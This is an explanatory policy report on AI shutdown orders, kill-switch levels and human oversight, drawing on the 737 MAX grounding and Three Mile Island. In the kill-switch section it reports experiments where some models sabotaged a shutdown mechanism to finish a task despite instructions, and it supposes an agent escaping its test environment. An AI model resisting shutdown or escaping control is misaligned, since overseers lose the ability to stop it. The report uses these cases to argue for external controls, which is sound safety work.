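# Shutdown orders and human-control requirements for AI after serious harm: precedents, powers and compliance costs

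## What regulators can order, and where an AI system can be stopped

A shutdown order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop, suspend or withdraw a system or one of its components. Governments have used such orders for decades after accidents with aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and have recently begun to use them on products that run on artificial intelligence (AI). A controllability requirement, which applies before anything goes wrong, is a legal duty to show that people can supervise, correct and stop a system. An early example dates from 1893, when the United States Congress required railways to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control a train's speed (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

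Regulators need both the legal power to make an owner stop an AI system and a built-in means of stopping it, because either is of little use without the other. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, reviewed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding rule about stopping a system, whether a public power to order a halt, a duty on a firm to carry one out, or a duty to build in the means.

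Perez examined 1,213 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Of these, 972 ended without a stop, meaning the system kept running or the harm ran its course. A stop was possible in 632 of those 972, but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. For physical harm the proportions were reversed, with legal authority missing in only 20% of cases.

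Two AI models did the first round of coding for these figures, and they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents. Perez also counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, which raises the count of 506. The reversal is the more important finding for a regulator who has to answer for deaths and injuries, though it rests on just 64 incidents. It suggests that a power to give orders will often fail in such cases unless the system was already required to be controllable.

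### The range of orders

Regulators usually have options between leaving an AI system alone and switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of responses to AI models that prove dangerous after release. The title phrase has since appeared in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that calls for measures "calibrated to the severity" of the risk.

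Suppose a bank's customers use an AI assistant that answers questions about their accounts and makes payments when they ask. The AI company that developed the assistant and the model behind it is the provider, and the bank, which uses the assistant in its own work, is the deployer. After an update, the assistant starts sending some payments to the wrong people.

The mildest response is throttling, where the regulator lets the assistant keep working but limits what it can do, for example to fifty payments an hour and none above £200. The assistant still makes mistakes, but slowly enough for staff to catch and reverse them.

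Disabling one capability goes further. The bank switches off payments and keeps the question-answering, so customers can still ask for a balance but must pay their bills another way. This works only if the designers kept the two functions separable. Perez notes that Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard asks developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint. A regulator would want to know how long that takes before setting a deadline in an order.

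A firm can also leave every function on and suspend only some users. If the wrong payments all come from one type of business account, or if fraudsters have learned to trick the assistant, the bank can cut off those accounts alone. This requires the firm to be able to tell its users apart. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic, under a US order to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

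Reverting the assistant to the model it ran before the update lets customers keep the service, but without the update's improvements. This is possible only if someone has kept the old model in working order. It also brings back that model's faults, which may include security holes that the update closed.

A full shutdown turns the assistant off for everyone. Payments still have to go out, so the bank uses a fallback, perhaps telephone staff or the menu-driven software it had before. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, gives state agencies this kind of power by allowing them to require a system's temporary suspension, recall or reassessment after a serious incident.

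If an authority orders the assistant withdrawn from the market, the provider must stop supplying it to anyone and may have to take back or disable the copies already in use, including those at banks that never saw a mistaken payment. The authority can also ban it from returning. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, obtained a court order that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. The order, which Perez discusses, also required the company to delete any models derived from the images it had collected.

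The ranking is rough. Suspending one large employer's account on payday may do more harm than switching off everybody's payments overnight.

### Where the switches are

A kill switch is any technical means of stopping a system quickly, wherever in the system it sits, and an AI system can have several. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts them into "intervention levels". Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with the technical control to carry out an order. The owner need not be the company that developed the AI.

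The model in an AI assistant only produces output, usually text. When the bank's assistant makes a payment, the model writes a request, and an ordinary program that holds the passwords and digital keys to the payment system carries it out. If the program's keys are cancelled, it can't move money, even if the model keeps writing requests.

The application level is the closest to the harm, and the deployer usually controls the switch. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes controls that revoke the credentials of an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) or isolate it from the rest of a company's systems. These controls sit outside the model, and experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez reviews, support that design. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the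 shutdown. The tests were artificial and nobody knows how common the behaviour is in ordinary use, but they are evidence against any switch that works by asking the model to stop.

The provider controls access to the model. Most businesses don't have their own copy, so their programs send requests to the provider's servers. The provider can refuse requests from one customer or all customers. If it refuses the bank's requests, the assistant stops responding, but payment instructions the program has already issued may still go through.

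An AI system can also be stopped through the data centres and chips it runs on. Companies that rent out computing power can already suspend a customer's account, and in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rates this control as deployable now. However, a customer can move to a supplier in a country with laxer rules, and a firm that owns its machines doesn't need a supplier. Off switches inside the chips would take longer to introduce. One design would spread thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each of which would halt part of the chip when permission lapsed. But new chips take years to design and longer to displace the old ones. None of the legal instruments in Perez's survey that are now in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that a deployed system runs on.

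A system can also be stopped at the network level, where internet service providers and domain name registries can cut the connections it needs if they agree to. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus firms, registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain it. One participant later said the group could not force anyone to do anything.

The table combines the owners that Perez identifies with the kinds of action that Ji and colleagues describe, and the bank supplies what is missing.

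| Level | Who holds the switch | A narrow action | A broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Deployer, or the cloud company that runs its program | Cancel the assistant's payment keys | Shut down the whole assistant |
| Model access | Provider | Refuse requests from one bank | Refuse requests from every customer |
| Data centre and chips | Cloud company, data-centre operator or power utility; chip maker or regulator for controls inside chips | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the whole data centre |
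| Network | Internet service providers, domain registries | Block one internet address | Cut the links between many addresses |

Broader action does more collateral damage because more people share whatever it turns off. Revoking the payment keys removes one function for one bank's customers. If the provider stops answering all requests, every other business that relies on the same model loses its tools too. Cutting power to a data centre may also take down a hospital's records and a payroll system that have nothing to do with the bank or with AI.

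Ji and colleagues therefore want officials to look for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. Blocking an address or cancelling an account may be enough to stop a criminal who misuses a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped from its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, and the people who control them would have to coordinate. Before giving an order, an authority has to find out where the incident originates, who owns the right switch and how to contact them. It also needs a way to check that the measures worked.

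Even a well-targeted shutdown can fail to prevent harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the usual argument that people can always turn a computer off: that they notice the danger in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that interrupting it creates no greater hazard. A shutdown at any level also doesn't undo completed actions, so somebody would still have to recover the bank's misdirected payments.

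### Models that anyone can download

Three of the four levels depend on an identifiable company running the model or renting out the machines it runs on. With an openly downloadable model, there may be no such company. The developer publishes the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy, alter and run it without asking. The developer therefore can't stop them by refusing requests or suspending accounts. A regulator can order the developer and the download sites to take the file down, which slows the spread of new copies but doesn't stop existing ones from running.

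*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI models in use and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. That figure describes large commercial providers, and the paper treats models on people's own hardware as a gap in its coverage. Users can also remove a model's internal safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data of their choice, though controls on outside platforms can survive this.

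Deletion is also hard to prove. Rite Aid had to confirm its deletions in a sworn statement, since an outsider cannot readily establish that no copy of a model survives. Shutdown orders for downloadable models therefore work against one deployer at a time. If the bank had built its assistant on a downloaded model, a regulator could still make the bank switch it off, but it could not stop the same model from running on ten thousand private laptops, because nobody keeps a list of those laptops.

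### Human oversight

A person or an automatic rule has to decide when to use a switch. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor a system, understand its outputs, and can override or stop it. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* summarises three models from European ethics guidelines. Under human-in-the-loop oversight, a person takes an active part in the process, as when a clerk approves each of an AI assistant's payments before the money leaves the bank. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, the assistant pays by itself while a clerk monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. Under human-in-command oversight, managers decide whether, when and how to use the assistant.

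An approver slows down every payment, and the wage cost rises with the number of payments. A person who only monitors the system costs less but is a weaker check, because attention fades when action is rarely needed. Both may defer to the system when it is wrong. Ben Green, whose study of forty-one oversight policies Perez cites, concluded that such policies legitimize algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot actually perform. This is a serious objection to regulators letting a system restart merely because a person has been assigned to oversee it.

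The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) is more hopeful, arguing in a checklist on human intervention that oversight can work if its design suits the setting. High-risk uses call for "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe oversight processes", supported by documentation, training and technical safeguards, while lighter arrangements may be enough elsewhere. A person need not be involved in every stop. The bank could automatically freeze payments once complaints pass a certain number, and only then call a clerk.

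### Five questions for every case

Lawmakers want AI kill switches, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that it remains unclear who activates them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. Older industries have had to settle these questions, as well as how a stopped system returns to service and who pays. These five questions make it possible to compare a grounded aircraft with a disabled chatbot.

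1. What was the trigger, the event or finding that gave an authority the power to act? It may be a death, a financial loss or evidence of a defect. Many AI rules leave the company itself to judge whether the threshold has been crossed; Perez found only two risk triggers, in Korean and Vietnamese law, that do not depend on the regulated firm.
2. Who made the decision? A regulator, a court, a minister and the company's own managers can all stop a system, with different powers and at different speeds.
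3. What did the decision stop? For the bank it could be the payment function, which is one AI component of a larger service, or the assistant, or the model that a hundred other firms use.
4. What was the restart condition? The authority may ask for a repair, a test, new oversight or simply the passage of time. AI law is especially weak on this point, and none of the forty instruments in Perez's survey gives a complete account of when operation may resume.
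5. What did it cost, and whom? The bank pays for telephone staff, engineers and lost business. Its customers pay too, if the rent goes out late.

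## Aviation: the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in May 2017. Two crashed within five months, killing everyone on board: Lion Air Flight 610 off Jakarta on 29 October 2018, with 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, with 157. Both times, flight-control software pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading, and the pilots failed to stop it. The US regulator relied on pilots to override the software after the first crash, but regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the second.

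### How one sensor pushed the nose down

The software is called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall or in hard turns, these engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft's return to service (FAA, 2020). MCAS restored the feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that balances the aircraft between nose-up and nose-down. With the stabiliser moved towards nose-down, a pilot has to pull harder to raise the nose.

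MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, and only at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Airliners rarely fly that way. The MAX has a sensor on each side of the fuselage to measure the angle, but the original MCAS used only one of them at a time. The FAA review shows how a single fault could grow:

1. A sensor gives a reading that is far too high, perhaps because a bird has bent its vane or a repair shop has calibrated it wrongly. The flight computer accepts the number as valid.
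2. Once the flaps are up, MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, by as much as 2.5 degrees. A full command therefore lasts a little over nine seconds.
3. The pilot presses a switch on the control wheel to trim the nose back up, which interrupts MCAS.
4. Releasing the switch resets MCAS. Five seconds later the false reading is still there, so MCAS moves the stabiliser again.
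5. Each command starts from wherever the stabiliser happens to be. If the pilot has not fully undone the last one, the movements add up until pulling on the column can no longer hold the nose up.

The false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to sort through several apparent emergencies. A message that the two sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but on the MAX it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

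On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor and nobody caught the error. The fault also appeared on the flight before the crash. That crew used two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, which disabled MCAS, and flew on to their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the problem and deal with it. One crew's success was weak evidence for this, since the next crew to fly the aircraft faced the same fault and died about 13 minutes after take-off.

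### The first response: a procedure for pilots

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding rule requiring owners to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The FAA can issue one when a defect exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The FAA received the first analysis of Lion Air's flight recorder on 4 November 2018, assessed the risk the next day and issued an emergency directive on 7 November.

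The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) gave airlines three days to revise the flight manual but did not mention MCAS by name. The revised procedure applied if the stabiliser moved without a command and the pilots saw any of nine listed signs, one of which was the sensor-disagreement message that many aircraft did not have. Pilots had to disengage the autopilot and control the nose with the column and the electric trim, then set the cut-out switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight. If necessary, they had to turn the stabiliser by hand with a wheel in the cockpit.

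The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), as printed in the US government's official journal, required no changes to the aircraft themselves. It estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft for one hour of work, or $3,825 for the 45 aircraft then on the US register. The FAA called the directive interim and had already instructed Boeing to address the software. The old software was still in use when Flight 302 took off four months later.

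According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew set the cut-out switches but then could not move the stabiliser by hand. After the electric trim came back into use, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The hand wheel is harder to turn at high speed, and the revised checklist advises pilots to slow down. The US National Transportation Safety Board later argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft with the procedures they had.

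Even if the Board was right, the directive had left too much to the crew. They had to pick out one fault among several alarms, act before the stabiliser had moved too far and keep the speed low enough for the hand wheel to work. Some crews will manage this and others won't. For the return to service, the FAA set a stricter test, under which safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The test also gives crews fewer chances to make the opposite mistake of overriding a safety system that is working properly, as operators did at Three Mile Island.

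### Who grounded it, and on what authority

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its own MAX aircraft on the day of the crash. China's regulator issued the first grounding order, on 11 March 2019. That same day, the FAA described its support for the investigation in a notice to other authorities, its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). The European Union's regulator, EASA, grounded every MAX from 19:00 UTC on 12 March through its *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019). Canada also acted before the United States. More than 40 countries had imposed bans by the time the United States did, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*.

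President Donald Trump announced the US grounding on the afternoon of 13 March. *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) described it as a reversal of the FAA's initial support for the aircraft, and *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (Axios, 2019) described it as a retreat from the agency's strategy of reaffirming that the MAX was safe.

The FAA had waited for data linking the crashes. It received satellite tracking data for Flight 302 on 11 March and worked on it until the early hours of 13 March, the day evidence from the wreckage showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration in which MCAS could activate. Other regulators had acted on the resemblance between the crashes, since both aircraft were new and crashed soon after take-off. No third MAX crashed during the delay, but the FAA had left hundreds of US flights a day exposed to a fault it already knew about.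 In the FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the acting administrator cited only "some similarities" that made a shared cause worth investigating.

The US aviation statute lets the FAA investigate and issue orders. Under a separate provision, the FAA administrator only has to find an emergency in air safety to issue an order that takes effect immediately, without a prior hearing or court approval. After the grounding order, the FAA had to begin a proceeding to deal with the emergency, and anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

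The FAA barred US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. The FAA could permit flights to storage or maintenance bases if they carried no passengers, and Boeing could obtain experimental certificates to test a repair. An individual or small business that broke the order risked a civil penalty of up to $13,333 per flight, and an airline could lose its operating certificate. The order set no end date or conditions for restarting flights, and would last until the FAA administrator judged it unnecessary.

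The MAX does not meet the handling rules without MCAS or a comparable replacement, so a design with neither could not win approval. This was an obstacle to letting the fleet fly with MCAS switched off, even though the FAA found that pilots can fly and land safely if MCAS fails during a flight. The rules tolerate losing the function only for the rest of that flight. The same obstacle could arise with an AI component, because a regulator can switch it off and leave the product running only if the product is both safe and lawful without it.

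### What had to change before the MAX could fly

The FAA proposed its conditions for returning the 737 MAX to service in August 2020 and received about 230 submissions from the public. It issued the final version, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), that November. Owners had to install new software, identified by version and part number, on both of the aircraft's flight control computers before the aircraft could fly again.

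The new MCAS uses both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it turns itself off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on. Boeing chose a threshold that allows for normal differences between the two sides of the fuselage but still catches a dangerous fault. Many commenters wanted a third sensor, and some wanted MCAS to remain available after a failure. The FAA replied that a system must survive a single failure only if the aircraft can't fly safely without it, so MCAS could shut down. However, if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS continues with the other. The FAA accepted this because a second failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and could cause only one MCAS command.

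The software also stops MCAS from repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS now issues one nose-down command, of at most 2.5 degrees, each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold. Pilots can interrupt the command with the trim switch, and releasing the switch no longer allows MCAS to issue another. MCAS resets only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold.

A further limit ensures that the pilots keep control of the aircraft. The computer compares the stabiliser's position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference grows too large, the computer disables MCAS while the pilots can still hold level flight with the control column alone, without having to find a switch or turn a wheel. The FAA doesn't expect the aircraft to reach this limit, given the other changes, but required it as an extra safeguard.

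Some of the repairs were unrelated to the cause of the crashes. While reviewing the whole stabiliser system, Boeing and the FAA found that a very rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser and would need a quick response from the crew. Each flight computer now checks the other's commands and can block them. Boeing and the FAA also found wires too close together to meet a 2007 safety rule, and Boeing had to reroute them. When an owner has to reopen a design to fix one defect, the regulator is likely to find others, so any forecast of the restart date is unreliable.

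Boeing revised or added eight emergency checklists and made the sensor-disagreement message standard. US airline pilots had to complete ground training and sessions in a full flight simulator before flying the MAX again. Before the crashes, pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training.

Regulators and airline pilots from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union evaluated the procedures and training in September 2020. In separate tests of the design, Boeing and the FAA put four airline crews in a simulator and gave each at least four of seven failure scenarios, including a sensor reading that was wrong by 40 degrees. Eight pilots are a small sample for a fleet that thousands would fly, but the result is easier to trust because the new design relies much less on pilots' actions.

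Every grounded aircraft in the US fleet also needed a test of both sensors and a readiness flight to at least 20,000 feet with the flaps up. In its return-to-service timeline, the FAA (2020) committed to inspect in person every aircraft built during the grounding before certifying it.

Boeing supplied the data and did most of the testing, but the FAA made every finding of compliance itself instead of delegating some to Boeing staff. More than 40 FAA employees worked on the review full-time, and the agency put the total at over 60,000 hours. They analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests and ran about 50 hours of their own. An independent board, with members from NASA and the US Air Force, also checked the redesign.

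The public could read a description of how the new MCAS behaved, but not its code. The FAA argued that nobody could interpret the code outside an aircraft or simulator, and that a description was enough for useful comments. It may have been, since several comments contained detailed engineering arguments, but outsiders still had to trust that the software matched the description.

The FAA lifted the ban on 18 November 2020 in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). Two days later, a new directive replaced the emergency order for US aircraft already in service. Each aircraft could return to service once its owner had done the required work and the pilots had trained, without waiting for the rest of the fleet. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, called the grounding the longest of a jetliner in US history.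 Other countries made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines did not resume 737 MAX flights until January 2023.

### What it cost

The repair itself was cheap. The FAA estimated the following costs for each of the 72 aircraft on the US register:

| Work on one aircraft | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Install and check flight-control software | $85 |
| Revise the flight manual | $85 |
| Install and check display software | $85 |
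| Reroute stabiliser wiring | up to $10,505 |
| Test both sensors | $850 |
| Total | up to $11,610 |

That comes to at most about $836,000 for all 72 aircraft, some of it covered by Boeing's warranty. Wiring accounts for about nine-tenths of the total. The estimate leaves out the readiness flight, for which the FAA had no cost data, as well as pilot training, storage, lost ticket sales and software development. Airlines that wanted permission to fly with certain related equipment out of order each faced about $7,650 in paperwork costs.

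Boeing's own losses were much larger. In January 2020 it estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. It delivered 256 MAX aircraft in 2018, 57 in 2019 and 27 in 2020, and halted production for part of 2020. Aviation Today (2020) reported that about 450 finished aircraft were in storage awaiting delivery when the ban ended. Later estimates put the direct cost at about $20 billion and the indirect cost, including lost orders, at about $60 billion. The indirect figure is much less certain, because Boeing would have lost orders in 2020 anyway due to the pandemic.

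Compensation to airlines made up $8.3 billion of Boeing's January 2020 estimate. Boeing expected to provide it over several years and not entirely in cash. The figure is Boeing's allowance for what it would owe and doesn't measure what the airlines lost.

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, and Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. The department agreed to defer prosecution in a settlement worth just over $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal fine, while $500 million went to the families of the dead and $1.77 billion to airlines. Boeing had already set aside the airlines' share, so adding the whole settlement to its earlier losses would count that money twice.

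The case reopened after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in January 2024. The blowout also led to a separate grounding of about three weeks. That May the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the settlement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the deal in December. Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing avoided prosecution by committing more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families. The judge dismissed the charge that November, although many of the families objected.

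### How far the precedent applies to AI

MCAS consisted of rules that people had written. Engineers could identify and change the condition that activated it, the switch that reset it and the distance it could move the stabiliser. A mechanic could confirm that both computers had the approved version, which would behave on the next flight as it had in the tests. The FAA could therefore set exact limits and ask Boeing to show that MCAS stayed within them.

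A trained AI model is much harder to repair in this way. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no engineer can find and delete the equivalent of the five-second reset. Further training may remove a fault but change the model's behaviour elsewhere. The same request can produce different answers, and providers often replace models with new versions to which old test results only partly apply. A bank can't list and test every message that might lead its assistant to pay the wrong person, as Boeing could with the ways a sensor might fail.

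Parts of the MAX repair would still work for AI, because they don't depend on knowing why the software issued a command. The bank could have an ordinary program compare each payee with a second record, block the payment if the two differ and cap the total the assistant can send. Inspectors could read and test that program much as they did MCAS. Such limits suit actions that are easy to measure, like a payment or the angle of a stabiliser. They are far less useful against bad medical advice, which has no equivalent of a 2.5-degree maximum.

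The FAA's stricter test for pilots applies to AI systems with few changes. A regulator that lets an AI system restart because a clerk or driver can take over when it fails is relying on that person much as the November 2018 directive relied on pilots. The regulator would need evidence that ordinary users can recognise the failure and have time to act. A design that stays safe even when users react slowly would be better still.

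The FAA also had advantages that an AI regulator may lack. Every airliner has a registration and an airworthiness certificate, so the agency knew which 72 US aircraft its directive covered. There is no similar register of downloaded AI models. The FAA had also certified the MAX before it carried passengers, so it had design documents and test results to work from, even though Boeing had misled it about MCAS. The grounding still lasted 20 months, even with those records and software that engineers could read. If no authority had examined an AI system before an accident, the regulator would have to assemble such records while the system was shut down.

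## Nuclear power: Three Mile Island and the orders that followed

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 one of its two reactors, Unit 2, partly melted, in the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. Unlike the faulty automatic system that the 737 MAX pilots failed to overcome, the reactor's automatic cooling system worked, but the operators, misled by their instruments, cut it back. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, shut down plants of similar design and then spent years changing how people run them.

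### Shutting down without an order

In reactors like those at Three Mile Island, electromagnets hold control rods above the core, where uranium atoms split in a chain reaction and give off heat. If pressure, temperature or another measurement passes a set value, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets. The rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. A power failure also releases the rods, so the shutdown needs no electricity.

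*Technical specifications*, a US federal regulation in the eCFR, makes the settings of automatic safety devices part of a nuclear plant's licence. The licence also sets safety limits on the measurements that matter most for keeping radioactivity contained. Operators must set the devices to act before the reactor reaches a limit. If the reactor exceeds a limit anyway, the operator must shut it down, investigate the cause and wait for the NRC's authorisation to restart.

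The licence also lists equipment that must work while the reactor runs. Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling systems, either of which could cool the core alone. If one breaks, a second failure would leave the plant with no emergency cooling. In a 1980 letter, the NRC explained that licence conditions generally require all such duplicates to be operable, so that safety does not depend on a single piece of equipment. The operator typically has a fixed period, often 72 hours, to repair the broken system, and must shut down the reactor if the repair isn't finished in time.

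The NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation* also includes one plant's rule for failures worse than those its individual conditions cover. The operator must immediately put the reactor into hot shutdown, which stops the chain reaction but leaves the water hot and under pressure. If staff don't correct the problem, they must then cool the plant to cold shutdown within the next 36 hours.

The NRC set the shutdown conditions when it approved the licence, so no official has to make a decision when the pump breaks. The operator has to comply even during a heatwave. By contrast, the US aviation regulator spent days analysing data after the second 737 MAX crash before it acted.

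Fixed rules can also require a shutdown when it is the less safe option. The NRC's *Issue 59* points out that shutting down may require the broken equipment, in which case keeping the reactor at power during the repair could be safer. The NRC could rewrite licences to allow for this, but working through every combination of faults would be a large task and would involve many borderline judgments.

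### How the operators made the accident worse

The accident began at about 4 a.m., when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes most of the sequence:

1. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. The chain reaction ended, but radioactive decay kept producing heat, at first about 6% of the full-power level, so the core still needed cooling.
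2. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.
3. A control-room light led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the electrical command to close.
4. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the system.
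5. No instrument measured the water level over the core. The operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure, and assumed that the core was covered as long as that level was high. It was rising, and their training had taught them not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water.
6. The main coolant pumps began to vibrate because the pressure was so low, and the operators turned them off. The water level dropped, and the core overheated.

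The reactor shut down within seconds of the first fault, and all of the damage came after that. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak.

The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it didn't put all the blame on them. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level had risen there too, and the operators had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company warned that a repeat at full power could damage the fuel. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both knew about the incident, but neither passed clear instructions on to other plants.

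Little radiation escaped. The NRC puts the average dose to the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects. With no known deaths, the orders that followed rested on the harm a similar failure might cause.

### Closing the plants with the same design

Two weeks earlier, the NRC had ordered a group of reactors to close because of a software error. An engineering firm had used a computer program that could underestimate the stress on safety-related pipes. On 13 March 1979, the agency gave the owners of five reactors 48 hours to shut them down, according to the NRC's *Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979). The owners also had to "show cause" why the plants should not stay shut while engineers redid the calculations, which put the burden of proof on the owners.

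The closures removed 4,107 megawatts of generating capacity, and customers could expect higher electricity prices. The Fort Myers News-Press's *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979) reported that the NRC was not allowed to consider the economic and social effects of its safety actions.

The agency moved more slowly after the accident itself. At a meeting on 25 April, the Union of Concerned Scientists (1979), a campaign group, urged it to close every Babcock & Wilcox plant immediately. The NRC issued its orders between 7 and 17 May, about six weeks after the accident. The group thought the orders were too weak and petitioned for the immediate shutdown of two of the three reactors at Oconee in South Carolina.

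Seven operating reactors had to shut down or stay shut until their owners improved the plants' ability to cope with sudden disturbances, such as a loss of feedwater. The president of a Mississippi power company complained that the closures threatened summer supplies. The NRC (1979) told the member of Congress who passed on the complaint that it had cleared the last of the seven on 6 July, before demand usually peaked. The last clearance came no more than 60 days after the first order.

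The closures were short because the NRC required only the most urgent improvements before restart and let owners complete the longer-term modifications "as promptly as practicable" while the plants ran. The 737 MAX fleet, by contrast, stayed grounded until every required repair was ready. Dividing the work restores service sooner, but people are exposed to the remaining faults in the meantime, and the regulator has to keep checking that the owner finishes the work.

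### New control rooms and better-trained operators

In November 1980 the NRC set out the longer-term changes in NUREG-0737, which turned its post-accident action plan into specific requirements for operating plants and those awaiting a licence. Several of these requirements concerned information the Three Mile Island crew had lacked. Plants had to show the actual position of relief valves and give operators instruments that would reveal a poorly cooled core. They also had to review their control rooms for confusing layouts and bring the most important safety readings together on one display. A supplement in December 1982 gave more detail on the control-room work.

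Other requirements added a technical adviser with engineering training to each shift and made operators' training and examinations tougher. Plants also had to rewrite their emergency procedures so that a crew could respond to symptoms, such as water close to boiling, without first identifying the accident. New instructions required operators to leave emergency cooling on until temperature and pressure readings showed that they could safely reduce it.

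Operators could still override the automatic system, but only on better evidence. Banning overrides completely would also have been risky, because automatic systems can fail or start unnecessarily.

The NRC also opened an operations centre staffed around the clock and expanded its resident inspector programme, so that at least two inspectors now work at each plant. The agency says that all these changes significantly improved safety. No US commercial reactor has melted down since, but meltdowns are so rare that this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems.

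### Six and a half years for an undamaged reactor

Unit 1, the other reactor at Three Mile Island, was shut for refuelling on the day of the accident and was not damaged, but it stayed closed until October 1985. One senior NRC official could approve a restart at each of the seven similar plants after checking the urgent improvements, but the commissioners reserved the decision on Unit 1 for themselves and required a public hearing first.

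The hearing examined both the equipment and whether the company was fit to run a reactor. Some operators then turned out to have cheated in their 1981 licensing examinations, which reopened part of the case. Corroded tubes in the steam generators also needed repair. A local group argued in court that the NRC had to consider the psychological harm of a restart, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1983. The commissioners approved the restart by four votes to one in May 1985, but further litigation delayed it until October.

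The company caused some of this delay itself. But companies also have no test of their managers' honesty comparable to testing a valve, which an engineer can do in an afternoon. A regulator that makes trustworthiness a condition for restart should expect a long closure and say early what evidence it would accept.

### What the accident and the new rules cost

The clean-up of Unit 2 cost about $973 million, according to the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Workers began removing fuel in October 1985 and finished in January 1990. That year the owner planned to set aside $229 million to dismantle the plant eventually.

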